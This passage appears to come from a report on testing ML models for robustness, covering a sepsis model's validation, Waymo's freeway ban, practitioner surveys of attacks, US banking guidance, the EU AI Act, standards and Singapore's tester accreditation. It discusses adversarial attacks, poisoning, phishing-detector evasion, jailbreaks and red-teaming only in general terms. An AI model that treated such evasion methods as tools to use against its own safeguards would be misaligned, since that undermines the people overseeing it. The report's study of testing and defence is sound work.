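|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
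| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one everywhere. The results roughly agree with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had measured at three sites of its own. The new model lost little accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had reacted.

A hospital can't tell from a good AUROC alone which alert threshold to use or what share of flagged patients will have sepsis. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and Emory's staff would get many more alerts if they used Michigan's threshold of 14. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was about a third as common at MetroHealth.

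Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. At Michigan, that removed 30% of the sepsis cases. A model that catches 60% of the remaining 70% catches about 42% of all cases, so a manager who reads only the 60% figure will overestimate how many cases the model catches.

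Staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

Testing a model that is already in use can also bias the results. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alerts themselves could make some of the model's predictions count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch, which suggests that this effect was not large. They did not measure whether the model saved lives, and they advise each hospital to validate it locally.

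### Driverless cars in construction zones

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that a separate incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. Human drivers are expected to handle freeway closures and traffic breaks, even though both are unusual.

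The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". The entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May.

According to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the ban covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its commercial permit. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, although the DMV had no power to require this. Rides on city streets continued. The restriction stays in place until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, according to Technopolis News.

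Waymo nevertheless reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. The mileage is large, though the analysis is the company's own.

The record and the ban are compatible. A count of injury crashes excludes incidents in which nobody was hurt, however dangerous they were. An average over so many miles is also a poor measure of risk in rare conditions. If one mile in 10,000 passes a freeway closure, 100 million miles include only 10,000 such miles. Even if the crash rate on those miles were 100 times the rate on other miles, the overall rate would be only about 1% higher.

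The ban reduced the danger before anyone had repaired the software, which no test could have done. Waymo can still work on a repair, since freeway testing with trained specialists continues, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo had presumably tested its corrections after the May incidents, but only observation on the road showed that they were not enough. A bank can similarly limit a model's use by sending every payment of one unfamiliar kind to an analyst until the model handles that kind properly.

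Such limits can reduce service far from the original failure, as when passengers in Phoenix lost their freeway rides because of events in California. The limits also depend on someone noticing the failure. A car inside a closed work zone is easy to notice, but a missed sepsis case looks like any other patient who gets worse. Epic's first sepsis model had been on the market for about three years before the Michigan results appeared.

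### What practitioners report

Researchers have mostly studied how often attackers cause failures by asking the people who build and defend the systems. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to whoever built the models and whoever was responsible for security, sometimes the same person.

Of the 28 organisations, three said they secured their machine learning systems, 22 said they did not, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. The paper's figure of 25 organisations without the right tools seems to include those three bodies. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst still ranked targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware as the top threat, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Ten organisations chose poisoning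 as the attack that would hurt them most, and two chose adversarial examples.

The sample leaned towards organisations that worry about security, with ten cybersecurity companies and only two banks. It included no start-ups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe. The interviews didn't cover distribution shift or other accidental failures, so they can't show whether these organisations had more trouble with attackers or with changing data.

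Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems, but only five (3.6% of the sample) described attacks on machine learning. Two of those five were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that the respondents themselves doubted were deliberate. Of the other 19 reports, six were data breaches, four were ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine were too vague to classify.

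The remaining three look nothing like the attacks in most papers. In one, job applicants were spamming a recruitment system to see what worked. Another respondent reported, without details, that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. In the third, workers who labelled the training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Five cases in a random sample of 139 would be consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 8%, but this sample was not random. The researchers started with their own contacts, then messaged members of online groups, including one for IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members had probably thought about attacks more than most. As a useful check, the researchers also asked about an attack they had made up, which supposedly deleted a model before anyone had trained it. Respondents rated it clearly less relevant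 than the real attacks, but some were still highly concerned about it.

The most recent survey is much smaller. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, recruiting them through posters at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through their university's alumni message board. Five had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, including privacy leaks and reverse engineering as well as evasion. With only 12 respondents, that result is consistent with a true share between roughly 15% and 72%.

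People with a security background were more concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. In a second study, 15 students attacked a practice chatbot by feeding it misleading training data, and afterwards more of them thought machine learning and security were connected. This result is useful for designing courses but gives no estimate of how common attacks are.

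The three surveys don't show a trend, because their questions and the kinds of people surveyed differed. They also omit any attack that the victim never noticed. For example, if a bank accepts a thief's payment as legitimate and the cardholder doesn't complain, the bank has no incident to report.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that came from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

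The researchers then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

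They also described how Facebook detects spam. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated test messages, and every layer mixes machine learning with other methods. Deep learning matters most in the last layer, which few messages reach. The verdict draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. Most academic attacks, by contrast, target a model on its own. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also complain, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, that researchers often study models in isolation when companies use them as parts of larger systems.

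Attackers can also use expertise instead of computation. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

This evidence may miss successful gradient attacks, because the sample contained only phishing pages that the detector had classified with low confidence. A successful attack could make the detector highly confident that a page was harmless, just as early attacks made image networks confident in wrong labels, and the experts would then never see the page. An incident database can also miss these attacks, since victims may not know how an attacker got through or may prefer not to say. The researchers concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

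*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. This shows that the view is still current but adds no new evidence for it.

The claim in the title is also narrower than it sounds. Attackers who guess still get past models, and defending a model only against gradient-based attacks does not protect it from them. Attackers need gradients even less with language models, because they can write attacks in ordinary language or have another model write them. The argument is a reason to test the whole system with realistic, low-effort attacks, not to stop testing. Co-author Hyrum Anderson later helped develop an automated jailbreak at Robust Intelligence, which also hosted a webinar about the paper.

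### Security measures or robust models

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build robust models. A robust model costs more to train and usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and other measures can often stop an attack.

They support this with a simple cost model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model is wrong on attacks only as often as on other inputs. If a successful attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the two models cost the same when

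$$z=\frac{kpA}{1-p+kp}$$

If both kinds of error cost the same, $k$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $z=pA$. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks on 1% of inputs, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even if training it costs nothing extra. The result changes a lot with the cost of an attack:

| Cost of a successful attack, relative to an ordinary mistake | Acceptable accuracy loss if 0.1% of inputs are attacks | Acceptable accuracy loss if 1% of inputs are attacks |
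|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.1 points | 0.95 points |
| 10 times | 0.9 points | 8.7 points |
| 100 times | 8.6 points | 48 points |

The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's study were on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. On these assumptions, a loss of that size would make sense in three of the six cases. But the assumptions favour the robust model, since even the best model on RobustBench fails on about a quarter of images under attack.

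Raff and colleagues recommend making the model harder to reach, for instance by requiring customers to register with a credit card, instead of using robust training. They also suggest adding hand-written rules and retraining regularly so that an attack soon stops working. Experts can also check a random sample of predictions to put an upper limit on $p$. If they check 3,000 and find no attacks, the share of attacks is probably below 0.1%, provided that they would recognise one.

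According to the paper, robust models are worth having only if someone has already stolen the model or its data, or if the company ships the model to users who can take it apart. The second case applied to Cylance's antivirus software, for which the researchers see robust methods as one of the few workable remedies.

One weakness of the cost model is that it treats $p$, the share of attacks, as fixed. Thieves who find a flaw in a bank's fraud model will use it again and tell others, so $p$ depends partly on how robust the model is. A low rate in last year's audit is therefore weak evidence that next year's rate will be low.

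The paper's ratings of which attacks are realistic also rest partly on its authors' judgement. It calls poisoning unrealistic for the average company, but two of the five attacks in the 2022 survey were poisoning. It rates attacks that require full knowledge of a model as impractical, which is harder to defend now that many companies build on language models whose weights anyone can download. It estimates that robust training increases computation by a factor of 100 to more than 1,000, whereas the increase was roughly eightfold for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

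Even so, the main advice seems right for most models. A model that forecasts how many staff a branch needs has few attackers, and the bank would gain little from making it robust. But the fraud model faces thieves every day, and a payment a thief has moved abroad is much harder to recover than one the bank blocked by mistake. The bank needs the security measures for that model and probably some robustness, at least against the changes thieves are known to make.

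### Singapore's testing pilot

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot to study how outsiders test real applications. The pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies, from Singapore and eight other places. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results.

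The rules kept the trial close to real use. Each application had to be live or intended for release, and someone other than its builder or user had to test it. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the language model inside it. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and health care. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff and five for outside users, and most kept a person involved in the process.

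Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check outward-facing applications for harmful content. A public benchmark can measure whether the bank's assistant knows general facts about mortgages, for example, but not whether it quotes that bank's early repayment fee correctly. Testers therefore most often used data made for the particular case, and many added adversarial attacks or simulations of rare situations. According to the foundation, nobody had the right test data to hand, and people had to put effort into making it, with help from AI.

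The foundation also recommends checking the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Suppose the assistant retrieves last year's list of fees, but the fee in question hasn't changed. The answer is correct and would pass a test of answers alone, but the same fault will produce a wrong answer once the fee changes. The foundation considers these checks necessary for agents, which take several actions in a row.

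Testers mostly relied on people or other language models to judge the answers. Many participants said that model judges were convenient but needed their own controls, and the foundation advises calibrating them against human judgements. People were essential at every stage, which limits how cheap such testing can become.

The three risks that interested most deployers were poor accuracy and robustness, breaking rules specific to the use, and harmful content. These concerns are much closer to what Robust Intelligence's first customers wanted than to the attack-centred products that security companies now sell. But the 17 organisations agreed to outside testing, so they are probably more careful than most. The foundation also wants to help build a market for testing, and participants asked for a scheme to accredit testers. The pilot is good evidence of what testers do with a real application.

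### Do better test scores mean fewer failures?

These surveys and trials don't show whether test scores are related to later incidents. The three surveys did not compare the two, and the Singapore pilot was designed to record how people test applications, not to track the applications afterwards.

The sepsis studies come closest, because they compare a vendor's figures with later results in hospitals. Epic's figures predicted those results poorly for the first version of its model and fairly well for the second, which addressed problems with the first version's design and let hospitals tune the model. But these studies measured accuracy, and a hospital would also want to know whether fewer patients died, which depends on how staff respond to the alerts.

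A direct study of whether robustness tests predict serious incidents would need many systems. Suppose 10% of systems that fail a test have a serious incident within a year, against 5% of those that pass. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 systems in each group. They would also have to find several hundred systems that had been released despite failing the test, or persuade owners to release them.

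A survey that simply compares companies could wrongly make testing look harmful. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations which had experienced a circumvention had more protective measures in place, probably because an incident leads a company to add protection or because a company with more protection notices more incidents. To avoid this problem, researchers would have to record test results before any incident and monitor every system in the same way.

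A bank could start with its own models by checking, after each serious failure, whether any test before release had covered that situation and what the result was. A few dozen such cases would show which tests to add and which have never found anything, though they wouldn't prove that testing prevents failures.

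## What laws and standards ask of robustness testing

Bank supervisors, European lawmakers and standards bodies all expect some robustness testing, but none of their main rules sets a minimum score. The organisation that builds or uses the model chooses the measure and the acceptable result. Several of the rules are voluntary or do not apply yet.

### US banking guidance

From 2011 to 2026, the main US document on the subject was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve guidance letter on model risk management. Under SR 11-7, as Robust Intelligence quotes it, testing a model included "demonstrating that the model is robust and stable" and finding situations where it performed poorly. Validators were also supposed to check that the output stayed within an expected range when the inputs changed slightly. RIME's single-feature test does something similar, but the letter left both the size of the change and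 the expected range to the bank.

SR 11-7 called for validators who had not built or used the model and had no stake in the result. The bank had to keep monitoring the model after release, because new products, customers or market conditions might make it unsuitable. For example, the growth of phone payments would have been a reason to review a fraud model.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with the guidance that the first section drew on to describe model risk. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew a 1997 guide for examining credit-scoring models, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

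The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A bank that lost a lot of money through an untested fraud model could therefore face supervisory action.

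The new description of testing no longer includes the phrase "robust and stable". Its examples include data quality checks and "out-of-time" testing, in which the bank tests the model on data from a different period than the training data. This can reveal some distribution shifts that an ordinary held-out sample would miss. The guidance does not mention attacks on models.

The rule on independence is also looser. The experts who challenge a model need enough independence to stay objective, but the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the use or monitors the model more closely. After release, the bank compares predictions with outcomes and considers changes when the errors exceed its own thresholds.

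The guidance covers models a bank buys as well as those it builds. A supplier may refuse to share its code or training data, but the bank should still find out how the model works, validate it and monitor its results. If the bank hires an outside tester, it has to oversee the tester's work.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving". At a large US bank, it would cover the fraud model but not the assistant, which can start refunds and is harder to test. The regulators say only that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such systems. The OCC says they plan to ask banks for information about their use of AI. Waiting is understandable because tests of language models go out of date so quickly, but for now attackers have the most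 freedom with the systems the guidance excludes.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law, but its robustness requirements do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit or jobs. The Act's list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection, so the requirements do not cover a bank's fraud model.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must guard against feedback loops, which could arise if a loan model learned only from applicants it had approved. Providers must also address threats such as data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The term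 "adversarial examples" comes from the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, which appeared eleven years before the Act.

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that Article 15 gives no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds for robustness. Other parts of the Act set procedures but no numerical thresholds. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. Providers must also tell buyers what accuracy they measured.

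The law therefore requires a pass mark but lets the provider choose it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider also does its own conformity assessment (the formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements), so no outsider has to approve the pass mark before release.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, which were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation, since other parts of the Act still apply.

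### The missing European standards

The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that would turn the Act's general duties into working procedures. These standards are voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to one in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers.

The robustness standard is among the least advanced. A 2025 entry from DIN, the German standards institute, lists accuracy and robustness together as one part of a planned "trustworthiness framework". In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed parts of that framework on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on accuracy or robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists a separate robustness project that began on 4 August 2026, just under 16 months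 before the first duties apply.

The European standards bodies can work quickly. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they announced an exceptional measure to speed up the work and an upcoming consultation on a quality management standard, which was out by July 2026. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The cybersecurity standard may settle some questions about attacks before the robustness standard is ready.

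Quality management is probably easier to standardise than robustness, because it concerns how a company organises its work. A robustness standard has to suit a loan model, a medical scanner and a system that grades exams. Tamponi and colleagues worry that a standard written for all of them will be so general that each provider interprets it arbitrarily. They want every assessment to state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand, much as researchers state a loss and a threat model.

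### NIST and ISO documents

NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy, AI 100-2, is a voluntary reference work. Its 2025 edition classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Like Barreno and colleagues in 2006, it separates poisoning from attacks on a finished model, and it adds categories such as prompt injection. The bank could use it as a checklist when writing a threat model, or to make sure a supplier means the same thing by "evasion". It sets no minimum for how many attacks a system should resist.

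NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), also voluntary, covers the wider process under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates a system's security and resilience and records how far its performance may fail to carry over to conditions outside those it was developed in, a problem known as distribution shift. The framework explicitly does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. The AI Verify Foundation in Singapore has published documents that map its testing framework onto NIST's, so companies that work in both countries can reuse some of their evidence.

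The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on robustness, ISO/IEC 24029, but it covers only neural networks, which excludes, for example, a fraud model built from decision trees. Part 1, from ISO/IEC (2021), is a technical report that surveys methods. European standards bodies adopted this overview in 2023. Part 2, also from 2023, covers formal methods, which include the abstract interpretation that AI² uses. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* lists Part 3, on statistical methods, as a draft.

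Like the definition of robustness that NIST quotes, the series leaves the tester to choose the circumstances. It offers guidance on measuring robustness under those circumstances but does not set a general pass mark.

### A vendor's claim to "fulfill" the AI Act

Robust Intelligence's documentation claimed much more than these rules allow. It described the AI Act's requirement for a risk management system covering a product's whole life and stated that the company's full stress testing suite "fulfills" this requirement. The claim appears beside several categories of test, including the one for abnormal inputs such as missing values.

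The Act was still a proposal when the company wrote this documentation, which describes what the Act "proposes". The company therefore could not have assessed the suite against the final text, and a bank that relied on the page after 2024 would have needed to check the claim again.

Under the draft, the main problem would still have been that risk management includes decisions that no software can make by testing a model. The table separates these decisions from what testing can do for the duties in the final Act. It also includes the old US rule on independence because the documentation discusses it too.

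| Duty | What a test result can show | What people still have to decide or do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify foreseeable risks (Article 9) | Data faults and groups for which the model is less accurate | Who could be harmed, and in what ways |
| Estimate risks in intended use and foreseeable misuse (Article 9) | How often the model fails on the inputs tested | Define the use, choose which misuse to consider, and judge how serious each failure is |
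| Test against thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Whether the model met them | Choose the metrics and thresholds |
| Reduce risks and accept only tolerable remaining ones (Article 9) | Whether a repair lowered the error rate | How much harm is tolerable, and whether to release the system |
| Learn from use after release (Article 9) | Drift, and changes in accuracy once labels arrive | Investigate complaints and act on them |
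| Allow human oversight (Article 14) | Whether the software raised an alert | Give someone the time, training and authority to overrule the model |
| Reach an appropriate level of robustness (Article 15) | Performance under the changes and attacks tested | Choose realistic changes and attacks, and decide what level is appropriate |
| Have disinterested people validate the model (SR 11-7) | Nothing | Choose validators with no stake in the result |

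The suite might find, for example, that a loan model wrongly predicts default for 12% of self-employed customers who repay, compared with 6% of employees who repay. This is useful evidence of a risk the bank might never have looked for, but the bank still has to decide whether to retrain the model, send self-employed applicants to a loan officer, or stop using the model for them. A Medium or High warning isn't enough to make that decision, especially since the company changed the preset thresholds for some warnings between versions.

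Most of the documentation's claims about SR 11-7 were more careful, describing the suite fairly as something that "helps fulfill" the guidance. But the documentation also quoted the rule that validators should have no stake in the result, and presented a category of compliance tests as fulfilling it. The person who runs a test still chooses the data and the thresholds and decides which warnings to ignore, even if the test can produce the same figures whoever runs it. For human oversight, the documentation cited the product's user-friendly interface and notifications. These would help a loan officer who has authority to reverse a decision, but they don't give anyone that authority.

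The same mistake is easy to make with newer products. A bank can use a red-teaming report to help show that it tested its assistant for prompt injection, but it still has to decide whether the assistant should be able to issue refunds at all.

### Checking the testers

If the provider can choose the test and the pass mark, a buyer may want to know whether the tester is competent. Singapore's government announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026, after participants in its 2025 testing pilot had asked for accreditation. The programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

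To accredit a firm, assessors examine its testing competence, track record, ability to deliver and finances (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). The accreditation lasts a year and covers only specific kinds of testing (AsiaOne, 2026, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*). The short period makes sense because attacks change so fast.

It is hard to tell how demanding the assessment is. *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, published by the AI Verify Foundation in May, named six interested organisations, and five of them were the first to be accredited. They may simply have been the most experienced testers in Singapore. AIDX and Resaro also had an interest in the scheme, since people from both had argued for common standards or accreditation after the pilot.

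AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* explains that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one time. It does not cover later changes to the system or differences between the tested setup and the real one, and such differences were part of the trouble in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises. The buyer remains responsible for accepting any remaining risk.

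The scheme is for firms that test generative AI applications, so it would help the bank find a tester for its assistant but not for its fraud model. The foundation cites a government starter kit as an example of the guidelines behind the technical assessment. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, an early version of the kit covered four risks: hallucination (false statements), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. It did not cover distribution shift, and neither did most of the security companies' products. A separate kit for AI agents, launched in October, does include continuous monitoring and retesting.

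In the latest US move, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House in December 2026 to form internal teams and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of that month. Reuters reported the agreement in a story The Jerusalem Post carried as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the end of December, the companies are also to announce a process for controls that stop models from entering digital systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and independent board committees should have met by then to review compliance.

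*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord that contains these commitments "nonbinding". The companies will also hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is awkward because an auditor who helps draft a standard has an interest in finding that it works. Reuters reports no required qualifications for the auditors and no duty to publish their findings. If the findings aren't published, a bank that rents one of these models will learn little from the audit except that it took place.

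### Should a rule set a number?

A fixed threshold would stop a company from choosing an easy target or lowering it after a bad result. It would also make the law easier to enforce, since a regulator can more easily show that a model scored 88% when the law requires 90% than show that its robustness was not "appropriate". A small company without specialists might also welcome a clear target. Testers in the Singapore pilot wanted different testers to get the same result on the same system, and Yifan Jia of AIDX asked for standards that would make results from different tools and vendors comparable.

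Test results are comparable only if they come from a common method, and a numerical limit achieves little without one. Suppose a rule required an attack success rate below 1%. In Gray Swan's contest, Claude Opus 4.5 would have met that limit if the rate were calculated per attempt, but far exceeded it if the rate were calculated per scenario. The rule would also have to specify the unit of measurement, the attackers' access and the amount of effort.

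The right measure also depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter's designers should accept blocking some harmless videos if that keeps harmful ones out, while a shop may tolerate false alarms to catch most thieves.

Even within one use, the same score can have different consequences. Imagine a rule that every fraud model must catch at least half of all frauds and raise false alarms on no more than 1% of honest transactions. A model that just meets both limits would behave very differently at two banks:

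| Per 10,000 transactions | Bank with 3.7% fraud | Bank with 0.1% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 370 | 10 |
| Frauds caught | 185 | 5 |
| False alarms | 96 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 66% | 5% |

The first bank's analysts would find a fraud in two out of three alerts, and the second bank's in one out of 21. Both models comply, but the second bank might reasonably want fewer alerts even if it missed more frauds, and the rule would forbid that.

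Another problem with fixed thresholds for attacks is that attacks improve. If a regulator had required 70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it would have approved a defence that later fell well below that level under adaptive attacks. Developers would also have a reason to train for the official test. Regulators could update the test each year, but then a system might lose its approval without having changed, and its owner would need time to repair or replace it.

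These objections are strong against setting one number for every high-risk system, but weaker against setting one for a narrow use where people agree on the harm and can measure it the same way everywhere. Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for principles and terms, separate standards for particular fields, and a shared, regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks. A field standard for loan models could set the minimum number of repaid loans that a bank must test in each group.

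A general law can let providers choose their own robustness thresholds and still set strict rules for evidence. It could require each provider to publish its threshold before testing and to show, at 95% confidence, that the system meets it. A provider that promised a failure rate below 1% would then need about 300 independent trials without a failure. The AI Act already requires thresholds to be set in advance, so the European robustness standard could add the publication and confidence requirements without setting one threshold for every provider.
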